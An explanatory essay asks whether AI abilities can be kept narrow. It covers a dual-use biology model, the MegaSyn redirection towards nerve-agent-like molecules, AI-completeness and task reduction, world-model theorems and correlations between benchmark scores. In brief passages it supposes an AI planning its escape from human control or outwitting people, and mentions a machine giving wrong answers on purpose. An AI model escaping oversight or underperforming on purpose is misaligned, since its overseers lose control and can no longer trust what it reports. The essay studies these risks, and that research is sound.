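# Do AI abilities arrive together? Task reduction, benchmark correlations and the case for narrow AI

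## What does it mean to keep AI narrow, and what would make it hard?

Narrow AI can do only a limited range of tasks, such as playing chess or driving a car. General-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task, and developers can adapt it to many more. The difference is one of degree. It matters to AI safety because a system that was excellent at one useful job and poor at everything else might bring much of the benefit of advanced AI with less of the danger. Whether anyone can build such a system depends on whether abilities (the kinds of task a model can do reliably) come one at a time or tend to come together.

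Drug design illustrates the problem. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a model for biologists and drug developers (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Pharmaceutical firms want such a model to predict which molecules will act on a disease and which will poison the patient. Somebody making a chemical weapon would also want to know which molecules are poisonous. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher who told the *Financial Times* that information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, some abilities that people could misuse in biological weapons work are also useful in medical research.

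Keeping AI narrow means making it strong at chosen tasks while leaving it too weak at the rest to do serious harm. For example, a developer might try to make a model much better at medicinal chemistry without making it better at weapons work. Several safety strategies depend on this being possible. According to one family of arguments, it should be hard, because people can use a system that solves one demanding task to solve many others. If abilities rise together whatever developers do, developers can't rely on those strategies, and safety has to depend on controlling who uses a broadly capable system and for what.

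### Three meanings of "narrow"

An AI system can be narrow in three ways. It is narrow by training if its developers trained it on a limited range of material or tasks. It is narrow in ability if it can do only a few kinds of task. It is narrow in permitted use if its owner or the law allows only a few uses.

In simple systems, the three properties usually occur together. *General-purpose AI models*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a model that identifies faulty components on a production line. Its makers train it for that one task, it can do nothing else, and nobody would try to use it for anything else. More powerful systems can have some of these properties without the others.

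OpenAI keeps GPT-Rosalind, its "purpose-built" model for biology, narrow by restricting its use rather than its abilities. The June 2026 version is GPT-5.5, the company's general flagship model at the time, with further training on life-science data. Its abilities outside biology are comparable to those of GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release. OpenAI advertises this breadth in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, since drug researchers also want a model that can write code and operate software. The company reviews each applicant's research purpose, governance and security before granting access, monitors use afterwards, and can revoke access. It also trained the model to refuse malicious requests, but it relies mainly on the vetting.

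The same separation appears in laboratory automation. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a chemistry review, calls for "a separation between capability and permission", in which the model may propose a reaction, but inventory limits, lists of allowed actions and an independent emergency stop control what the equipment carries out. These safeguards do not reduce the model's abilities.

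The drug-design program MegaSyn shows the reverse case, in which a system's abilities are narrow but its uses are not similarly limited. Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, reprints the 2022 paper on it, which Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi co-wrote. MegaSyn proposes molecules but cannot hold a conversation or plan an experiment. Its scoring normally rewards predicted activity against a disease target and penalises predicted toxicity. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the company that owned it changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity as well, and steered the search towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the scoring threshold. These included VX and many other known chemical warfare agents.

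*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect the search, but not how toxic the new structures were. Making a weapon also takes much more than a list of molecules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, treats predicting a protein's structure, designing a working protein, writing a whole genome and constructing a viable organism as distinct technical achievements. Weapons work therefore requires several abilities, and drug design may overlap heavily with some of them and hardly at all with others. Still, MegaSyn could do very little, and its few abilities served both the search for drugs and the search for toxic molecules. Keeping an AI narrow protects people only if the limits on its abilities allow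 the wanted use and prevent the unwanted one.

The remaining case is a system narrow by training whose abilities run past its training material. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a language model, which is a program that learns to continue text, that they trained only on English writing from before 1931. Digital computers did not exist then, let alone programming languages. The researchers nonetheless gave models of this kind a test of short problems in the programming language Python, with a few worked examples in front of each problem and a hundred attempts allowed. The models solved some. Every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples: in one, the model turned an encoding function into its decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. That is a modest achievement, and models with web text, which includes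 code, did far better. But the vintage models improved slowly and steadily as they grew. (The filter on the training text leaked a little, too. The model can recount some details of the Second World War.)

European regulators use the amount of training as a proxy for a model's breadth of ability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules gives a rough test, under which a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language, images or video. But a model above the threshold may not count if it lacks generality, and one below it may count if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

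Breadth also differs from strength. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) ask whether a system can be very capable but narrow, and propose a way to measure capability and generality separately. They sort a set of tasks by difficulty and plot how often the system succeeds at each level. The area under the curve measures capability, and how steeply the curve falls measures generality. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A system that solves every task up to level 5 and none beyond it has an area of 5, and so does a system that solves half the tasks at every level. The first is more general because it solves all the easy tasks, while the second is a specialist. Their own example of a specialist is an agent in a grid maze that reaches its goal only when the goal lies in the upper half. As they acknowledge, the measure captures only how evenly a system performs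 within one set of tasks, so it doesn't show whether a system that is good at mazes is any good at chemistry. Researchers need scores on many different tests to find that out.

### Making a language model and scoring it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, using many adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, developers show the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly make small changes to the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The talkie model has 13 billion parameters and was pretrained on 260 billion tokens. Developers don't choose specific tasks for the model to learn at this stage. It learns grammar, facts and some arithmetic because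 they all help it predict text.

Later training, or post-training, starts from the pretrained model and aims at particular behaviour. To get their model to answer questions, Levine and colleagues trained it further on question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model judge its answers to new prompts, and adjusted it towards the answers the judge preferred. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A developer who wants a narrow model can therefore leave material out of pretraining, or choose what to strengthen or suppress afterwards. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by strengthening a general model.

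A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One that OpenAI uses contains 108 questions on published laboratory protocols. Each question describes a procedure containing a planted error, along with the failed result, and the model has to say how to fix the procedure. The score is the percentage of questions the model gets right. The scoring rule matters as much as the questions, since some benchmarks allow one attempt, others count a success if any of several attempts works, and others take the model's most frequent answer. A score is evidence about an ability, but it can mislead because a model may have seen the questions during training or may refuse to answer something it could have answered.

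With scores for several models on two benchmarks, one can ask whether the scores go together. Here are five invented models.

| Model | Drug-design score | Virology score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 |
| B | 30 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 25 |
| D | 50 | 45 |
| E | 60 | 50 |

A correlation across models measures how far the models that score above average on one benchmark also score above average on the other. The averages here are 40 for drug design and 33 for virology. Model E is 20 points above the first and 17 above the second, which multiply to 340. Adding up the same product for all five models gives 850. Dividing this by the square root of (1,000 × 830) puts it on a standard scale and gives about 0.93, where 1,000 is the sum of the squared distances from the average in drug design and 830 is the same sum for virology. The scale runs from −1, where one score falls along a straight line as the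 other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where both rise along a straight line. A correlation of 0.93 is very high, but model C still beats model B at drug design and loses to it at virology.

### Observing and intervening

The best-fitting straight line through the scores in the table rises 8.5 points in virology for every 10 points in drug design. Suppose model C's makers train it further on medicinal chemistry until its drug-design score rises from 40 to 50. What happens to its virology score of 25?

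The table doesn't establish that extra chemistry training would raise the virology score to 33.5, the value on the line. The five models may differ mainly in how much pretraining they had, with more pretraining raising both scores. In that case, extra chemistry training might leave virology at 25. Alternatively, work on drug design might teach something that virology also needs, which would raise the score. Or the new training might overwrite some of what the model had learned and lower the score to 20. The same five rows are consistent with all three possibilities. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading skill among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and more schooling.

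Observational evidence comes from comparing models as their makers happened to build them, while interventional evidence comes from changing something about a model's training and comparing the result with what the model would have been without the change. Observational evidence is enough for some predictions. If a sixth developer follows the usual recipe and its model scores 70 at drug design, the table gives fair reason to expect a high virology score. But a developer trying to keep a model narrow is departing from the usual recipe, and the correlation describes models whose makers probably weren't trying to do that. A single success also wouldn't show up clearly in the correlation. If model C reached 50 in drug design while its virology score stayed at 25, the correlation across the five models would still be about 0.81.

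Interventions have problems too, mainly that it is hard to change only one thing. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and the same amount of computation but trained on web text instead of old books. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. The change of data therefore affected some abilities much more than others, which we could not have learned from a correlation. But the old text also had more errors, because software had transcribed it from scanned pages. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human ones, or 70% after a simple clean-up. Transcription errors may therefore explain some of the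 remaining gap.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is also an intervention, because OpenAI published scores for its starting model, GPT-5.5. The first four tests below measure useful research skills. OpenAI uses the other six to judge the risk of biological misuse.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1 | 27.5 | +2.4 |
| Genomics | 20.4 | 21.6 | +1.2 |
| Applied life-science research | 58.8 | 63.4 | +4.6 |
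| Laboratory work | 55.8 | 63.2 | +7.4 |
| Fixing published protocols | 37.3 | 36.4 | −0.9 |
| Fixing unpublished protocols | 44.1 | 53.3 | +9.2 |
| Biorisk knowledge | 78.3 | 81.1 | +2.8 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7 | 51.2 | −2.5 |
| Picking out proteins that bind | 0.4 | 3.1 | +2.7 |
| DNA sequence design | 13.8 | 13.6 | −0.2 |

The largest gain is on a risk test. This is not so surprising, since working out why an experiment failed is a skill that drug laboratories want and that would also help a weapons maker. OpenAI rated the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, the rating it had already given GPT-5.5. The virology score fell, and OpenAI notes that it did not specifically train the model on virology. Its text doesn't mention the other two declines, which are both under a point. On the 108 published-protocol questions, the decline of 0.9 points is about one question.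 The extra training seems to have improved some neighbouring abilities but not others.

Still, the evidence is thin. It comes from one model, and OpenAI gives no margins of error and published no scores from outside biology, where an unintended rise or fall would be most informative. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was trained on more life-science data, but it was also trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, which GPT-5.5 sometimes does. Part of any gain could therefore come from answering questions that GPT-5.5 declined. Comparing it with a copy of GPT-5.5 trained only to refuse less would have separated the two effects.

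## What does it mean for one task to reduce to another, and what does that predict?

A machine that can only square numbers can help us multiply. To find 7 × 5, we add the numbers to get 12 and subtract them to get 2. The machine squares both results, giving 144 and 4. Subtracting 4 from 144 and dividing by four gives 35. These steps work for any pair of numbers, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

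Computer scientists call this a reduction of multiplication to squaring. A reduction is a method for solving task X by translating it into instances of task Y and using a solver for Y. If X reduces to Y, a solver for Y can also be used to solve X, but a solver for X may not help with Y. Computer scientists treat the solver for Y as an oracle, a black box that returns the right answer to every instance of Y. The translation must take little computation, because otherwise it could solve X without the oracle. The usual requirement is polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

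Sometimes every problem in a class reduces to a single one. The class NP contains problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, such as finding a school timetable without clashes. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for everything in the class. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 problems are NP-complete. If some AI tasks were complete in the same sense, a system that solved one of them could solve every other AI task, and nobody could keep its abilities narrow.

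### AI-complete tasks

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s, by analogy with NP-complete. It began as slang for a problem that was "just too hard", according to a 1991 glossary of programmers' jargon. The glossary's examples were seeing and understanding language as well as a person does. People mostly still use the term loosely to convey difficulty, according to *AI-Complete*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum.

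In 2012, Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, tried to make the idea exact. He begins with an imaginary "human oracle", which takes a string of text and returns a string of text, and which can do anything that any human mind can do. An AI problem is any problem this oracle can solve. Three definitions follow:

- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time method can convert every AI problem into it.
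- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it. People need not be able to solve it themselves.
- A problem is AI-easy if it reduces to some AI problem.

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. People can pass the test, so it is an AI problem. Any other AI problem has a text input and a text output, so the judge can type the input as a question and expect the output as the reply. This conversion takes almost no time. Further reductions add other tasks to the class. For example, a system that understood speech perfectly could answer written questions, because ordinary text-to-speech software can read them aloud to it. Yampolskiy classifies programming as AI-hard, since one could ask a perfect programmer for a program that replies to the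 judge as a person would.

Chess doesn't qualify because a chessboard can't hold enough information. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so a position carries at most about 237 bits, or roughly 30 characters of ordinary computer text. Most questions are longer than that, and a chess program can only answer with a move.

The proof for the Turing test is very short because it follows almost directly from the definition. The test allows any question, so "translating" a problem into it just means typing the problem in. The proof therefore shows that a system that answers every question as well as people do can solve the problems people can solve, which is hard to dispute but not very informative. The proof also requires the test to be unlimited. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, restate the result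 for the test "in its general form" and describe how programs did well in real contests without anything like general ability. A program called A.L.I.C.E. won the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, three times with a long list of canned answers. Another, Eugene Goostman, convinced 33% of its judges by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English, which gave them a reason to forgive its mistakes. Neither program could have helped with an engineering problem.

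Even the unlimited version has a gap. The human oracle has the combined abilities of all people, while a machine can pass for human by imitating one fairly ordinary person, who can't answer most specialist questions. Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that Alan Turing expected a successful machine to get some arithmetic wrong on purpose, and a solver that deliberately gives wrong answers is no use in a reduction. To close the gap, the judge would have to demand the best answer any person could give, but then passing the test would mean having every human ability.

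A reduction only works if the solver accepts every instance the translation produces, which is a bigger problem for applying the argument to narrow AI. If the squaring machine only worked for numbers up to 10, it couldn't be used to multiply 7 by 5, because that requires the square of 12. Specialised AI systems are usually much more limited than this. A program that predicts protein structures takes a sequence of amino acids and returns a shape. It can't take a question about contract law as input, so improving it doesn't make it any more useful to lawyers.

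Language models remove part of this obstacle because they accept any text and return text. A chatbot built to help chemists will accept a question about contract law, but it may answer incorrectly, whereas the theory's oracle is always correct. Only testing can show whether a real model that is excellent at one kind of question is also good at the unusual instances of it that a translation would produce.

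### The argument from planning and modelling

Writers on AI safety forums usually make a looser argument that doesn't need an oracle. They start with tasks hard enough to matter to the world, such as running a company that beats established competitors or doing original science. A system can't do these by following a fixed recipe, because circumstances change and other people react. It has to plan many steps ahead and predict how the physical world and the people in it will behave. Planning and prediction are useful for almost anything, so a system that can do them for the wanted task can also do them for unwanted ones. *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, adds that the methods training finds most easily for problems developers want solved also work on problems they don't want solved.

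One example from a forum is an AI that has to create a billion-dollar company. A special-purpose program might do it by trading shares extremely well. But if the company has to sell a real product in a crowded industry, the program must outwit its competitors, and a program that can do that may be close to being able to outwit people in general.

This argument is more realistic than the one about the Turing test, but nobody has described a procedure that translates a plan for selling a product into, say, a plan for escaping human control. The argument claims instead that both tasks draw on the same components. It also leaves open how demanding a task must be before the components become general. Forum critics have pressed this point, arguing that the first AI to do important science might still be relatively bad at gaining power, just as evolution left humans much better at building civilisations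 than at proving theorems. On this view, planning comes in degrees and kinds, and a scientific system may have much less of the dangerous kind than a human scientist has.

Sometimes the claim is only that tasks are about equally hard. One forum participant offered to bet that there would never be a period of more than three months in which AI could write something as valuable to AI safety research as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* but could not drive from New York to San Francisco without human help. Events could refute this prediction, but it rests on a guess about difficulty. A system that could do the writing but had no cameras or means of steering would be no closer to driving the car.

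### Do capable agents need a general model of the world?

If demanding tasks require general-purpose components, it may be possible to prove it. The best-known attempt is *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). Researchers apply the term "world model" to video generators and learned simulators, among other things, and it "remains surprisingly ambiguous", according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). Richens and colleagues define it narrowly. Their world is a finite set of states. In each state an agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with some fixed probability. A world model is any good approximation of these probabilities.

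The agent takes a goal as an instruction. A goal can have several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of steps is its depth, n. The agent's failure rate, δ, is measured against the best possible agent. If δ = 0.1, the agent achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best agent could. Richens and colleagues prove that you can work out the probabilities of such an agent's world by giving it goals and watching its choices, even if nobody designed the agent to represent those probabilities.

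The method makes the agent bet on how often its actions will succeed. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a block with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to find this number. The observer asks the robot to make ten attempts and to commit beforehand to one of two goals, either that at most k attempts succeed or that more than k do. The robot's first move reveals its choice. The chance of at most two successes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect robot will therefore bet on "more than k" when k is 2 and on "at most k" when k is 3. From this switch, the observer concludes that the gripper works about three times in ten.

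A robot that sometimes chooses badly gives a blurrier estimate, and longer goals give a sharper one. For a true probability p, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, goals of depth 101 give an error of at most 0.07, and goals of depth 10,001 give an error of at most 0.007. In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues found that the average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though the agents failed some goals completely.

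This is a true reduction, because predicting the world reduces to achieving a small set of either-or goals, and a planner can use accurate predictions to work out how to pursue any other well-defined goal in that world. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn some sets of simple tasks only by acquiring enough knowledge to generalise, in principle, to any task. This is probably the closest anyone has come to proving that a task is AI-complete.

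The theorem gives the forum argument less support than it first appears to. "Any task" means any task in the same fixed world. A robot that has mastered its tabletop has a model of the tabletop, but the theorem doesn't imply that it knows anything about viruses. The theorem also assumes that the agent is already good at many long goals, whereas the forum argument tries to derive broad ability from one demanding task. Finally, the theorem shows that the agent's choices contain information about its world, but not that the agent uses that information to plan or could use it for anything else.

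However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate goals, where the next state decides success, can be perfect without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Even an agent with long-range goals need not learn about rare events, since the permitted error can be much larger than the probability of such events. That could matter for safety, because some dangerous knowledge concerns things that rarely come up in ordinary work.

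Later papers weaken the theorem's assumptions. The original covers only agents that never randomise and can see the whole state of their world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that randomise and see only part of the state, provided their failure rate is below one half. For agents that don't randomise, goals offering a choice between two sequences of steps are enough for the result to hold. Cifuentes points out that, oddly, when part of the state is hidden, the best way to pursue the goals in the proof is to move mostly at random after the first choice, and the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, the agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

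Other results bear more directly on narrow AI and somewhat favour it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent with a low average failure rate on a family of prediction tasks must keep track of the distinctions those tasks test. Nayebi also stresses that "necessity is task-relative", meaning that an agent can perform well without learning distinctions its tasks never test. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, similarly conclude that a robot that can carry out a limited set of instructions, such as picking up a block, must have a partial world model covering the situations and actions those instructions involve. In their tabletop experiments, planning with a partial model earned higher rewards than planning with a full one, because the robot spent less effort considering actions that wouldn't work.

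*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) covers the narrowest case, an agent with a single goal. It shows that the best policy for one such goal contains n log m bits of information about a world with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full description of the same world needs 1,900 probabilities, so perfect performance at one goal reveals very little about the world. Together, these results suggest that an agent's knowledge is about as broad as the tasks it has mastered. A demanding task will bring broad knowledge only if the task itself covers a lot of ground, as running a company does.

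### Understanding that nobody can use

In the working notes *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues that even if a system acquires deep and general knowledge while learning one task, that knowledge may be unusable for anything else. He imagines a program that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly. Perhaps the program must understand the mathematics to do this, but it only takes a text in one language and returns a text in another. Its users can't ask it questions, and it can't prove a theorem or propose a new one.

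Nielsen finds the same problem in closely related tasks. A perfect image classifier can identify what a picture shows without being able to outline each object in it. A program that outlines objects in still pictures can lose track of them in a video when one passes in front of another. He concludes that no narrow problem is AI-complete, because even if a system solved it, someone would still have to extract the system's understanding and apply it elsewhere, which may be difficult.

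This is a strong objection to treating a finished system as an oracle, but a weaker one against someone who can alter the system. The owners of MegaSyn, a drug-design program, needed only to change how it scored molecules to make it produce nerve agents. Somebody with a copy of the mathematical translator could train it further on proofs, and might need far fewer examples than if they started from nothing. Nielsen allows for this, but adds that one would have to establish it in each case. His objection is also weaker for chatbots, because users can ask for a translation and then a proof in the same conversation. The chatbot may do both badly, but not because of the way it takes in questions.

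People use "AI-complete" to make two different claims. In the translation example, the first is that researchers won't achieve perfect translation until they have general AI. The second is that anyone with a perfect translator could turn it into general AI without much more work. Only the second is a reduction, but people easily confuse the two because both imply that a perfect translator won't appear long before general AI does.

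The difference matters for keeping AI narrow. If only the timing claim is true, a perfect translator could still be a safe product. Researchers might use a general system to build a specialised translator that can do nothing else. If the repurposing claim is true, the translator would be easy to turn into a general system, and its owner would have to guard it accordingly. Most informal arguments for AI-completeness support only the timing claim, because they are based on the task and general AI both being very hard and include no account of how a solution to the first would make the second easy.

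### What a reduction costs

Real models make mistakes, and a reduction compounds them. Suppose that solving X takes ten calls to Y, and that any wrong answer spoils the result. If a model gets each call right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it solves X with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

| Accuracy on Y | Accuracy on X |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
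| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

A model remains nearly useless at X while its score on Y improves from 50% to 80%. Its score on X then rises steeply, with most of the gain coming after Y has passed 90%, when a benchmark for Y has little room left to show improvement. If X were a dangerous task, an evaluator who tested it when the model scored 80% on Y would see a score of 11%. That score would be accurate, but the next model could do much better.

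If the model can tell when a call has gone wrong and try once more, a 90% chance of success per call becomes 99%, and accuracy on X rises from 35% to 90%. Mistakes may also cluster, so that the model gets either all ten calls right or all ten wrong on a given problem, which makes it as accurate on X as on Y. Accuracy on X can also be lower, because the model has to translate each problem into the right ten calls. If it does this only half the time, it gets 50% on X even with a perfect solver for Y.

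### Why correlation is a weak test

If X reduces to Y, and models can carry out the translation, then models that master Y should also master X, but models that master X need not master Y. This pattern, one-way mastery, is easy to miss in a correlation. Here are two invented groups of 100 models.

| | Master both | Only X | Only Y | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0.53 |
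| Group B | 38 | 12 | 12 | 38 | 0.52 |

In group A, one-way mastery is perfect because all 30 models that master Y also master X. In group B, 12 of the 50 models that master Y violate it by failing X. Yet the correlation between X and Y is almost the same in both groups. Each model scores 1 for mastering a task and 0 for failing it, which simplifies the formula from the drug-design example. The numerator is the number of models that master both tasks times the number that master neither, minus the number that master only X times the number that master only Y. The denominator is the square root of the product of four totals (the models that master X, fail X, master Y and fail Y). The correlation is 1,200 / √(60 × 40 × 30 × 70), or 0.53, in group A and 1,300 / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50), or 0.52, in group B.

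The correlation can be much lower than this even when every model that masters Y also masters X. If 50 models master both tasks, 49 master only X and one masters neither, the correlation is 0.10, because almost every model masters X and so results on X barely vary.

Counting violations is therefore a better test, but the count must be compared with the number expected by chance. In group A, 40% of the models fail at X. If the two tasks were unrelated, about 12 of the 30 models that master Y would fail at X, so finding none is informative. In the example with a correlation of 0.10, chance would produce half a violation on average, so finding none means very little.

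The researcher also has to decide what score counts as mastery. Suppose the threshold is 90% for both tasks and X needs ten calls to Y. A model that scores 90% on Y will then score about 35% on X. It will appear to have mastered Y but not X, and the researcher could reject a true reduction. To guarantee 90% on X, the threshold for Y has to be about 99%.

Even if every model that mastered Y had also mastered X, that wouldn't prove that a reduction was responsible. Larger models tend to do better at most things, so if X is easier than Y, models will usually master X first whether or not the two have anything in common. A reduction requires one-way mastery, so many violations count against a reduction, but the absence of violations is weaker evidence for one.

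### Five predictions

Task-reduction arguments, taken together, lead to five predictions about real models:

1. Scores go together. Models that do well on one demanding task tend to do well on others.
2. Mastery is one-way. Where X reduces to Y, models that master Y also master X.
3. Abilities appear in a matching order. As models grow or train for longer, they master X no later than Y.
4. Training transfers. Practice on one task improves performance on others.
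5. One ability is hard to leave out. A model trained to be strong at the wanted tasks picks up the unwanted one anyway.

Only one-way mastery and the matching order follow from reduction itself. A model can't master Y before X, because it would then have mastered Y and not X for a time, which one-way mastery rules out. The order applies only to mastery, with the bars set as above, so a model may score 80% on Y long before it can do anything useful with X.

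Both predictions also require the model to carry out the translation. The squaring machine can't multiply on its own, because it can't add or subtract. Similarly, a model may be excellent at Y but never identify a problem in X as a version of Y. A person or another program could supply the missing steps, so a system assembled from narrow parts may have abilities that none of its parts has.

The other predictions need the further assumption that training builds components that serve many tasks, such as a general method of planning, instead of a separate set for each task. The forum argument depends on this assumption far more than on any reduction.

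Reduction alone implies only that the correlation between scores won't be negative, and the example above shows that it can be as low as 0.10. High correlations between many different tasks, including pairs with no known translation between them, would need another cause. One candidate is shared machinery. Another, as in the drug-design and virology example, is the amount of pretraining, which could raise all the scores even if each task had its own machinery.

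Transfer between tasks depends on how the model solves them. Even if X provably reduces to Y, a model may have its own routine for X that doesn't go through Y. Getting better at Y then won't by itself make the model better at X. Training on Y improves X only if it changes something the model also uses for X. The reduction gives no reason to expect training on X to improve Y, but this could happen if the model uses some of the same routines for both.

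Developers want to know whether they can leave a dangerous ability out of a useful model. They can't if the dangerous task reduces to the useful one and the model can do the translation, because a model that masters the useful task can then do the dangerous one too, even if the reduction doesn't work in the other direction. But for most pairs of useful and dangerous tasks, nobody has found such a translation, so the prediction that the two abilities arrive together rests on the tasks sharing machinery. Shared machinery may not be enough, because some tasks need particular facts as well as general skill. Nayebi shows that mastering one set of tasks doesn't force a model to learn distinctions that only other tasks would test. For example, a model that plans experiments superbly but has learned nothing about a certain virus would still have to get that information from somewhere.

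## How strongly do benchmark scores go together?

If demanding tasks draw on the same components, models that do well on one benchmark should tend to do well on others. This is the easiest of the five predictions to check, because checking it requires only a table of models and their scores. Psychologists have studied similar tables of people's test scores for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributed to all of them.

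When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and note that researchers have also found a general factor in dogs, orangutans and deer. Psychologists agree that the tests correlate but still argue about why, so accepting the pattern doesn't require accepting Spearman's explanation of it.

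### Components and factors

Ten benchmarks have 45 correlations between them, which is a lot to take in at once, so researchers use two methods to summarise them. How to interpret the results depends on which method was used.

Principal component analysis first rescales every benchmark's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1. It then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most under the same constraint while being uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

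Suppose that all 45 correlations are 0.7. The ten benchmarks are then interchangeable, so the first component weights them equally. Adding up ten scores gives a total whose variance is 10, for the scores themselves, plus 90 × 0.7, for each score paired with each of the other nine. That makes 73. Keeping the squared weights to a total of 1 means dividing by 10, which leaves 7.3. The ten benchmarks have a total variance of 10, so the first component's share is

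(1 + 9 × 0.7) / 10 = 73%.

The other nine components get 3% each. This calculation uses only the correlations, so the first component's share would be 73% whether the models had one shared ability or ten separate abilities that all rose with the amount of training. A large first component also adds no information beyond the correlations. Even if all the correlations were 0.3, its share would be 37%.

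Factor analysis splits each score into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark. In the simplest version, a score is the model's level on a common factor, multiplied by a number called the loading, plus a remainder. The remainder covers anything specific to the benchmark, such as confusing instructions, mistakes in the answer key or a skill that no other benchmark needs. In the example, one factor with a loading of 0.84 on every benchmark reproduces all the correlations, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7.

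This factor accounts for 70% of the total variance and 100% of the common variance, which is the part the benchmarks share. The first component reached 73% of the total because it also picked up a tenth of the 30% that is specific to individual benchmarks. All three percentages describe the same table, so a figure for "variance explained" means little unless the reader knows the method and whether the percentage is of total or common variance.

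Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes principal component analysis as factor analysis with the remainder set to zero. The components then have to absorb the quirks of every benchmark. This does little harm if the aim is to compress a table of scores, but it makes the components harder to interpret as abilities.

### The first studies of language models

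Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They concluded that the models' abilities were "not monolithic" and settled on three factors, which they labelled comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51, but language modelling and reasoning had a correlation of only 0.22.

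Burnell and colleagues had a small sample for this kind of work. They had to estimate 81 loadings (one for each of 27 tasks on each of three factors) from 29 models, 17 of which came from OpenAI and Cohere. By the usual standards, the three factors fitted the data poorly. A second, Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, grouped most of the tasks similarly.

Burnell and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions scored higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language modelling factor, which reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text. They suggest that a change to a model could improve one ability while impairing another, which is relevant to narrow AI. The models differed in many other ways, so the finding hints at such a trade-off but doesn't demonstrate it.

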